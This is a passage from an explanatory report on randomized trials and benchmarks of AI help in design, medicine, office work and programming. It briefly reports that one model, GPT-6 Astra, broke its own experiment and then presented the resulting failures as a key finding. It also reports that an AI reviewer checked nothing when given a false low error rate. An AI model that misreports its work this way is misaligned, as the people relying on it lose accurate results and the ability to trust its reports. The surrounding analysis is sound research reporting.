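| Comment panel | 7:41 shorter | 15:00 shorter |
| All three | 7:30 shorter | 22:46 shorter |

Designers saved time only on the comment panel, the most complex task, which they finished in 26% less time with the AI. The two simpler edits took them about eight minutes each. People with Figma Make sent an average of nearly three prompts for each of those edits, so for a skilled designer, explaining the change probably took about as long as making it. The designers' total time was 17% shorter, but the confidence interval for the saving runs from almost zero to about 15 minutes. In a second analysis, the saving was only three minutes and indistinguishable from zero. The researchers describe the 17% as significant in one passage and as not significant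 in another.

Product managers took 35% less time in total. The researchers summarize this as time saved on the less complex tasks, but their estimates show that managers also saved the most time on the comment panel. Unlike designers, managers saved time on the menu as well.

The 15 minutes that managers saved on the comment panel is based only on people who finished. Of all the managers, 56% completed the panel, and access to Figma Make raised their completion rate by 38 percentage points. That implies that about nine of 25 managers finished without the AI and 19 of 25 with it. The nine were probably the most skilled in their group, while the 19 included people who would otherwise have given up, so the finishers were not comparable even though the original groups were randomly assigned. The benefit to managers is probably larger than 15 minutes, since some of them would not have finished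 without the AI.

In this trial, a moderator judged quality by whether a design matched a picture. Participants also rated their own work, and 20% of those with Figma Make called it much better than what they could have made outside the study, compared with 2% of those without. The difference came from the managers. No expert graded the designs, and no one had to decide whether the app needed a comment panel, though such decisions take up much of a real design project.

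### Complexity and averages

AI saved designers the most time on their most complex task but made consultants worse at theirs. The comment panel was complex because it took many steps, but the picture showed the required result, so anyone could check the design against it. The Kleding case was complex because the decisive facts were easy to miss, and a wrong memo looked as good as a right one. AI may help most with long tasks whose results are easy to check, but two trials with different models, tools and professions are not enough to establish this.

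The average saving across such tasks depends on how researchers combine them. The Figma researchers' main figure, 20% less time, gives each of the three tasks equal weight. Adding up the minutes instead gives 27%, because the long comment panel task then counts for more. The average saving of about 15 minutes is the midpoint between the designers' saving and the managers', because the researchers recruited equal numbers of each. In a team with nine designers for every product manager, the same estimates would give an average saving of about nine minutes.

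The consulting trial's results are even harder to combine, because time saved and wrong recommendations are measured in different units. On the business case, AI saved each consultant about nine minutes. Over 100 memos, it would save 15 hours and lead to 19 more wrong recommendations, or about 48 minutes saved for each additional wrong recommendation. Whether the time saved is worth the extra errors depends on whether someone catches them before the chief executive invests in the wrong brand.

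## Physicians: how the user's questions and training change the result

The consultants' results changed with the task, but two people doing the same task with the same AI model can also get very different amounts of help from it. A chatbot works mainly from what the user types, and the user decides what to do with the answer. Trials with physicians show how much this matters, because researchers can also test the model alone on the same patient cases and compare its score with those of the physicians who used it.

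### GPT-4 scored higher alone than in physicians' hands

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 American physicians in late 2023. About half were residents, who are still training in their specialty. The researchers randomly assigned 25 physicians to use GPT-4 through ChatGPT and 25 to work without it. Both groups could also use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases under supervision. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them during training.

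For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, with up to two more for the findings that supported it and up to two for the findings against it, so this part was worth 15 points. The final diagnosis earned up to two points and the next steps together earned up to two, for a total of 19. A physician could therefore score 79% with the wrong final diagnosis and no useful next step. The researchers chose this rubric to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. Two physicians graded each case without knowing who had used GPT-4. Their agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

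Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated gain of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Physicians spent an estimated 82 seconds less on each case with GPT-4, but the interval runs from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more.

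The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone, three times each, and mixed its answers in with the physicians' for grading. Its median score was 92%, 16 points above that of physicians without AI (interval 2 to 30). The interval is wide partly because the model produced only 18 answers, but physicians who could use the model gained little of its apparent advantage.

### Where the advantage could have got lost

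The physicians may have worded their questions badly, in which case they need training in how to write prompts. They may have left out details of the case that the model needed, which software could supply by passing on the whole patient record. Or they may have received a correct answer and overruled it, in which case the model's reasoning needs to be presented better.

The trial can rule out only a simpler explanation, that the physicians ignored the tool. All 22 available transcripts showed that the physician had used GPT-4, and three others were missing because of technical problems. The paper does not report what the physicians asked or how they responded to the answers. The comparison with the model working alone doesn't separate the explanations either. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and included the full case, so the model had both better wording and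 complete information.

The rubric may also explain part of the gap. It gives points for a full list of findings for and against every diagnosis, which a language model produces in seconds and a physician under time pressure may cut short. Some of the model's 16-point lead could therefore reflect more thorough writing rather than better diagnosis.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a later trial, used the same cases and rubric with 70 physicians in the winter of 2024 to 2025. The researchers wrote the instructions for a customized GPT-4 themselves, instead of leaving that to the physicians, and showed participants how to paste in the whole case. One group saw the model's assessment before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers in with the case, and received a comparison of their assessment with the model's before deciding whether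 to change anything.

The group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and the group that saw it second scored 82%. The study had no separate group without AI, so the researchers used the second group's answers from before it consulted the model as the baseline, which averaged 75%. For the first group, this is still a comparison between randomly formed groups, and the gain was 9.9 points (interval 4.7 to 15). For the second group, it compares the same people a few minutes apart, and some might have improved just by looking at the case again. The model alone averaged 87%, which the researchers could not distinguish from either group's score.

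Physicians without AI scored almost the same in the two trials, 74% and 75%, so the larger gain in the later trial is probably due partly to how the model was built into the work. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting, because the new tool also offered more diagnoses than the physicians had to list and criticized their reasoning, and the later participants had more experience with chatbots. In 2023, 28% of the physicians had used ChatGPT at most once, while only 9% of those in the later trial had never used generative AI.

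The physician's own opinion can also influence the model's answer, which makes that answer less useful as a second opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it often did not. In a sample of cases where it had seen those answers, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had not seen them.

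Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's assessment in the prompt changes the diagnoses AI models suggest. They simulated conversations using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When the prompt included an expert's assessment, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when they saw the case alone. Part of this gain came from repeating the expert's list, which contained the right answer. When the prompt included an assessment that missed the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points in this test, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. The harm from a poor prompt therefore depends on the model, and a trial with an older one may exaggerate the problem.

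### Good advice that physicians did not use

Researchers can study overruling separately by showing every physician a fixed answer, so that nobody has to write a prompt. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 cases the assistant was right and the physician had been wrong, and in 61 of these, about a third, the physician did not adopt the correct answer.

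The 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomized trial that found similar losses with a much newer model. The 101 American generalist physicians in the trial wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any tool they liked. Plans were better when AI was available, but some physicians never opened it, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case. Physicians also left many appropriate recommendations from the transcripts out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's suggestions in those conversations alone.

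This study's rubric penalizes omissions heavily, and a physician may leave out a suggestion about counseling or follow-up because it seems obvious. The score difference between physicians who chose to use AI and those who did not was larger than the difference in the randomized comparison, but a selection effect may explain part of the larger difference.

### Training before the test

If physicians miss out on AI's help because they don't know how to ask for it, training should raise their scores. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 58 physicians in Pakistan in 2024 and 2025. All of them first completed a course on AI, which lasted 20 hours and included practice in recognizing wrong answers, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial. The researchers then randomly assigned the physicians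 to work with or without GPT-4o on up to six cases in 75 minutes, and graded them on a similar rubric.

Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | Model alone |
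|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, United States | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, United States | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Trained physicians, Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

(The figures for Goh and colleagues are medians and the others are averages.)

The trained physicians in Pakistan gained about 70% of the possible improvement, measured against what the model could do alone, while the untrained American physicians in 2023 gained about an eighth. The Pakistani trial cannot show whether training caused this difference, because all the participants were trained and the researchers randomized only access to the model. The Pakistani physicians also started 30 points lower, which left more room for improvement, and they used a newer model. The training could also have increased the measured gain if physicians who had just spent 20 hours learning to use AI put less effort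 into the cases they had to work on without it.

*Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, a trial in China, has a related problem. One group of doctors used ChatGPT after five minutes of training in it, while the other searched the literature after five minutes of training in how to do so. Any difference between the groups combines the effect of the training with the effect of the tool. We also can't assume that training helps, since the short course given to the consultants may have made their advice on the business case worse.

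Physicians can also benefit from AI without training. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, run at about the same time as the 2023 diagnosis trial, 92 American physicians answered questions about managing patients, such as which treatment to choose. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but *AI Consilium* (2026), a later study of AI second opinions, reports that they also took longer. The benefit of GPT-4 thus differed between diagnosis and patient management.

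### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment on whether physicians trained to use AI notice its mistakes. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. All could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

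Physicians who saw the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who saw the planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. The course evidently did not protect the physicians well, but the study had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse without it.

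The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the two losses combined in the 14 points. The physicians missed out on good advice, and some may have replaced their own correct answers with bad advice. Only the second loss would leave them worse off than working without the chatbot.

Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer before seeing the AI's advice. After seeing it, the physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The result depended on whether they thought the cited sources supported the assistant's answer. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize which answers came with convincing sources. Still, sources seem to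 make physicians more willing to accept both good and bad advice.

### Software that writes up consultations

Another medical use of AI, the *AI scribe*, requires much less of the user, who doesn't have to write a prompt. It records the conversation between physician and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the physician then checks and edits. Electronic health records, the software in which physicians keep patients' files, log how long each note is open, so researchers can compare the recorded minutes with the physicians' own impressions.

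*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. Physicians using Nabla spent about 10% less time on each note than the control group, while those using DAX showed no clear difference. Physicians using either scribe reported better well-being in surveys about burnout and workload.

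Researchers at the University of Wisconsin used a stepped-wedge design, which is a staggered rollout like the one at the customer support company, but with start times assigned at random. Everyone eventually gets the tool. With the scribe, clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours (about 22 minutes) per day on documentation, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They also reported less exhaustion and felt less detached from other people at work. Their professional fulfillment rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

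Studies tend to find larger effects when they are further from everyday practice or have no control group. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used simulated consultations and found that documentation fell from 36.3% of the consultation to 11.2%, a 69.1% reduction. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but it had no control group, and some of them might have felt better without the scribe.

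Recorded and reported savings can differ even for the same tool. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in one medical group where, according to the logs, users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on writing notes. That is a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most of the clinicians reported saving hours each week. The logs covered only the heaviest users, who should have saved the most, so the average saving for the full group was probably even smaller.

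### Why the clock and the questionnaire can both be right

One reason for the mismatch is that the two measures cover different hours. The clinicians in the pilot estimated the time they spent in the record system outside clinic hours, while the logs counted all their time on notes. For example, a physician might spend 60 minutes a day on notes without a scribe, 40 of them at home in the evening. With a scribe, the notes might take 50 minutes, 45 of them between patients and 5 at home. The log would show 10 minutes saved, but the physician would get back 35 minutes of the evening, which may matter more to someone close to burnout.

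The measures also capture different kinds of burden. The log counts a minute spent checking a draft the same as a minute spent reconstructing a conversation from memory, but checking may be much less tiring. The log also doesn't record that a physician who doesn't have to type during the consultation can look at the patient.

The ratings are still not a reliable measure of the benefit, because physicians know whether they have a scribe, and those who hoped for relief may report it. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) compared two scribes in a randomized trial with 160 clinicians, but they recruited volunteers and did not conceal which product each clinician was using. The surveys are good evidence that physicians feel better with a scribe, but weaker evidence of how much work it saves them.

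Even if AI saves clinicians time, they may not treat many more patients. In a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, those who adopted an AI scribe saw 0.49 more patients a week than expected without it, according to HealthDay (2026). Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved the most time. The clinicians were not randomly assigned, so these frequent users may differ from the rest in other ways too.

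### What a trial has to record

When a trial of a chatbot finds no benefit, the model may have been unable to help, or the users may have been unable to get its help. Telling these apart requires three scores for the same cases: the model's score with a carefully written prompt, the score of the answers it gave the physicians, and the score of the physicians' final work. Goh and colleagues published the first, 92%, and the third, 76%. If the answers in the transcripts would have scored 90%, the physicians received good advice and did not use it. If those answers would have scored 78%, most of the loss came from what the physicians typed.

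To calculate the middle score, researchers need complete transcripts, including the model's replies and the exact model version. They can check whether each prompt contained the decisive findings, and rerun the same question with the whole case pasted in. The problem was missing information if the score rises, and wording if it rises only after someone rewrites the question. Physicians should also write down an answer before they see the AI's, as they did in the study by Chanda and colleagues. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a physician overruled the AI's suggestion or already agreed with it.

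Measuring the effect of training requires four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without AI. If AI adds 2 points for untrained physicians and 10 for trained ones, training has raised the benefit of AI by 8 points, whatever it did to the physicians' medical skill. With physicians spread evenly over the four groups, detecting an 8-point difference between two benefits takes about four times as many people as detecting a single 8-point benefit, so a trial like the 2023 one would need about 200 physicians instead of 50.

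## Office tasks graded blind by experts: what checking costs

The physicians in these trials worked on cases with known diagnoses, so graders could mark their answers against a key. Most office work has no key, and the best judge is usually someone who does the same job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. It measures how often such experts prefer a model's work to a professional's when they don't know which is which.

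### How experts compare the work

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished product a professional made in response. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices. Other experts checked each task about five times. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

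For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranked the work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model tried every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model's score is based on almost 2,000 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of its comparisons.

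The graders sometimes had clues about which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who judged the same work agreed only 71% of the time, counting a win against a tie as half an agreement. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Averaging over 2,000 comparisons removes most of the random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a preference that most graders share.

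Appearance may be one such preference. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text. The text tasks come from different occupations, so formatting may not explain the whole gap. But when the researchers gave GPT-5 a prompt that mostly told it to check its layouts, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

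A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. The researchers gave a sample of GPT-5's losing work to other experts, who most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% for catastrophic failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

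### What the tasks leave out, and the latest scores

GDPval contains only work that a person can do alone at a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Each request contains nearly everything the worker needs to know. When the researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Models also won less often on longer tasks.

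Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that GDPval tasks have no irrelevant files to sort through and no clients who change their minds. They expect progress on GDPval to track real usefulness, but mainly for isolated tasks that people hand to an AI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing occupations by share of GDP. They argue that a benchmark for the most advanced models should concentrate on fields where AI will matter most, such as chip design and biology. That is a reasonable way to track the best models, but GDPval's broader mix is closer to the work of a typical office.

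By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74%, beating the professional in 60% of comparisons and tying in 14%. Brand and Burnham judged GDPval closer to its ceiling than the two similar benchmarks they reviewed. Much stronger models have come out since, so a current one would probably score higher.

### From 100 times faster to 1.12 times

OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GDPval that the best models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The speed figure compares the time a professional needs with the time a model needs to generate a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and the professionals took 404, so GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. GPT-4o, a weaker model, was 327 times faster by this measure but won only 12.5% of its comparisons.

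Somebody still has to find out whether the draft is any good. In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for an expert who asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 takes 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and an expert takes 109 minutes to review it. Without AI, the expert needs 404 minutes to do the task. The model's win rate of 39% stands in for the chance that the draft is good enough. Drafting and review always take 113.5 minutes, and in the 61% of cases where the draft isn't good enough, the expert spends another 404 minutes doing the task, which adds 246 minutes on average. The total is 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without AI, or takes 11% less time.

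The expert could also ask for a new draft after each failure. Each attempt takes 113.5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time, so getting a good draft takes 2.6 attempts on average, or 291 minutes. That is 1.39 times as fast as working without AI, or 28% less time. The table applies both methods to the four OpenAI models for which the researchers published figures.

| Model | Win rate | Draft alone | One attempt, then redo by hand | New drafts until one is good |
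|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1 min | 464 min | 882 min |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2 min | 398 min | 382 min |
| o3 | 35.2% | 3 min | 373 min | 317 min |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 min | 360 min | 291 min |
| Expert without AI | | | 404 min | 404 min |

Reviewing a draft takes an expert a little over a quarter of the time that doing the task does, so asking a model for a draft saves time only if the model succeeds on more than about 28% of tasks. GPT-4o succeeded less often than that, so an expert would have been faster without it.

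The researchers point out that these estimates understate the model's benefit in one respect, since a person who sees what went wrong can improve the prompt and will review the next draft faster. But the estimates also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which could overstate the benefit because a model that fails a task once is probably more likely to fail it again. The professionals reported the 404 minutes themselves, and other experts checked their reports. The 109 minutes are how long graders took the first time they judged a task, and an expert who has to sign the work might read it more slowly.

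The biggest assumption is that the expert redoes every losing draft from scratch. Many of those drafts were acceptable, and others may have needed only small repairs. Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, therefore replaces the single estimate with a range in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on what it means for AI to save time. If failed drafts need a full redo, the expert is 1.12 times as fast. If fixing them takes no time, the expert spends only the 113.5 minutes on drafting and review, and is 3.56 times as fast. Better drafts can't raise that upper limit, because it is calculated as if every draft were usable. Raising it would require faster or less review, or cutting the few minutes the model takes.

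The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of better models. If an expert accepted 74% of drafts, which is GPT-5.2 Pro's rate of wins and ties, and everything else stayed the same, a task would take about 219 minutes, 46% less than without AI. Review would take up half of the 219 minutes.

### The price of an error that gets through

Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert catches every bad draft, and they note that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Lijo's paper is mainly about this gap. An *escaped defect* is an error left in the work when the worker hands it over, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation.

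Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other thinks the draft looks good and hands it over after six minutes. A study that only timed them would find that the careless analyst saved 28 minutes more, though skipping the check may harm whoever later relies on the wrong figures.

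Lijo therefore proposes that studies report both the time saved and the extra escaped defects. The time saved is the average time without AI minus the average time with it. The extra escaped defects are the share of finished work containing an error when people used AI, minus the share when they didn't. To measure this difference, an auditor has to check work from both groups without knowing who used AI. The difference can be negative, because AI may catch mistakes that a person working alone would have left in.

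If a tool saves time but lets more errors through, the time saved divided by the number of additional errors is the *break-even defect cost*. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task, and 5 tasks in 100 contain an error with it, compared with 2 in 100 without it. Over 100 tasks, the tool saves 1,800 minutes and adds three errors, so it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with. If each takes two hours, the firm still saves 1,440 minutes. If each takes 20 hours, the firm loses 1,800 minutes. The 48 minutes saved per additional wrong recommendation in the consulting trial is also a break-even defect cost.

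The advantage of this measure is that the researcher doesn't have to decide how bad an error is. A wrong color on a slide might take a minute to fix, while a missed notice date in a lease could cost months of rent, and a reader who knows the stakes can compare them with the break-even cost. But the measure requires much more data than timing the work does. To reliably distinguish 5 errors in 100 tasks from 2 in 100, a trial would need roughly 600 tasks in each group, far more than most trials of professionals include. With fewer tasks, the measured difference in errors could easily be zero or twice the true difference, which would make the break-even cost almost meaningless.

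### How much checking is enough

Lijo also models how long a worker should check a draft, using search theory, which the military developed to decide how long to look for a target. Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and that a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Catching an error then saves 590 minutes. In each minute of checking, the worker has roughly a one in five chance of finding an error that is there, so another minute saves, on average, about 118 minutes multiplied by the chance that the draft still contains an error. Once that chance falls below 1 in 118, or 0.85%, another minute of checking takes more time than it saves.

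It follows that the worker should keep checking until the remaining risk of an error is 0.85%, however good or bad the draft was. That takes about 16 minutes if 20% of drafts contain an error, and about four if 2% do. A better model therefore makes the work faster, but it doesn't make it more accurate until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, when the worker should stop checking altogether. To be 95% confident that a model has reached that level, someone would first have to check 352 of its drafts on that kind of task and find no errors.

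A worker who trusts the AI too much will check too little. Suppose that 20% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes it is 2%. The worker checks for four minutes instead of 16 and, with less to repair, finishes about 12 minutes sooner. But 8.5% of the finished work now contains an error instead of 0.85%, and the extra errors lose the firm an average of 46 minutes per task. The firm's net loss is about 34 minutes per task, while a study that records only working time would show a 12-minute saving. In this example, a worker who makes the opposite mistake, believing the AI is ten times worse than it is, loses only about seven minutes per task by checking too much.

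The model rests on five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- The chance of finding an error that is still there stays the same from one minute to the next.
- A repaired draft has no errors left.
- The worker chooses how long to check so as to waste as few minutes as possible overall, including the minutes that other people will spend on errors.
- The worker decides on the checking time in advance and reads the whole draft, without stopping at the first problem.

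Real reviews often won't fit these assumptions. A long report may contain several errors, and an employee who never hears about the errors they missed has little reason to count their cost. In simulations, Lijo found that the simple relationship between error rates and checking time no longer holds if errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on. But whatever the pattern of detection, a worker who trusts the AI too much and underestimates its error rate checks no longer than one who estimates it correctly, and lets through at least as many errors.

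### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the model once, with AI reviewers and no human participants. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs like the one in the two-analyst example, each with nine figures from recent filings, and could look up one figure at a time. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Under the reviewer's instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. At these rates, checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

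In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. When the reviewer was given this rate, it checked every brief and no error escaped. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs still contained an error. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

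The reviewer didn't behave quite as the model predicts, since it almost always checked either every figure or none, instead of checking more as the error rate rose. We can also learn little about people from the experiment, because the reviewer's instructions stated the costs and it often did the arithmetic explicitly, while a tired lawyer is given neither the costs nor the error rate. A similar experiment with people would have to tell them different error rates for the same drafts and audit the work they handed over.

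Checking can also be wasteful, as one accidental result shows. Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review those drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, with no gain in accuracy.

### Models graded as employees

GDPval compares a model's work with one professional's version, which may itself be mediocre. The research organization Epoch AI instead graded models using a rubric of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI.

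Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such an error would take a lot of work to catch, because a reader who didn't check the setup could easily have believed the finding.

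*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for a new set of six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two Claude models matched the level of an outside contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that they would be poor reviewers of such work.

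No model passed any task, but that result is limited in scope. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks once a model masters them will always make models look further from doing the job than they are. The tasks also come from a single research organization. The score reflects only what was wrong with the work, so it doesn't measure whether correcting a draft that meets 82% of the requirements is faster than starting from scratch. To measure that, Epoch would need to time its staff doing both, as in the GDPval formula.

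### Tasks that are hard to score

METR has run into the same difficulty while measuring how capable AI models are. Its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, AI companies can also use such problems to train models automatically, so models may improve faster on them than on work where success is a matter of judgment.

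METR therefore added some tasks of the second kind. In one, models had to design a new test of AI systems that METR could use in its research. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work on the design task "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

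The same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the checkable tasks in METR's original set. This fits METR's results, but neither measures the gap precisely. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and most of the human completion times in its new set are estimates, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve on this kind of work.

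## Open-source developers in 2025: slower with AI, convinced they were faster

The length of task a model can complete alone doesn't show how much it helps someone using it, so METR has also timed programmers at work. Earlier experiments had found large time savings. In one, programmers built a simple web server in 56% less time with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, argue that this exercise is unlike most software work and probably resembles code that the models saw in training. They instead ran a randomized trial on real work in large programs that the participants knew well.

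### 246 issues and a coin toss

The participants worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. These projects keep a list of *issues*, mostly bugs to fix and features to add. To resolve an issue, a developer submits new code, which another developer usually reviews before it becomes part of the program.

The researchers recruited 16 developers through their own networks, online forums and the contributor lists of popular projects. Most had over a decade of experience, and on average they had contributed to their project for five years. The projects included scikit-learn, a library for machine learning, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and they generally had high standards for new contributions.

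Each developer listed issues they wanted to work on, split into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none if they expected no help. Otherwise, they could use a search engine but not generative AI. "With AI" in the results therefore means that the developer was allowed to use it. In the screen recordings that the researchers checked, developers didn't use AI on 16% of these issues.

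Because the developers defined each issue before the coin toss, the researchers could compare how long the same kind of work took. Counting lines of code might make longer code look like more work.

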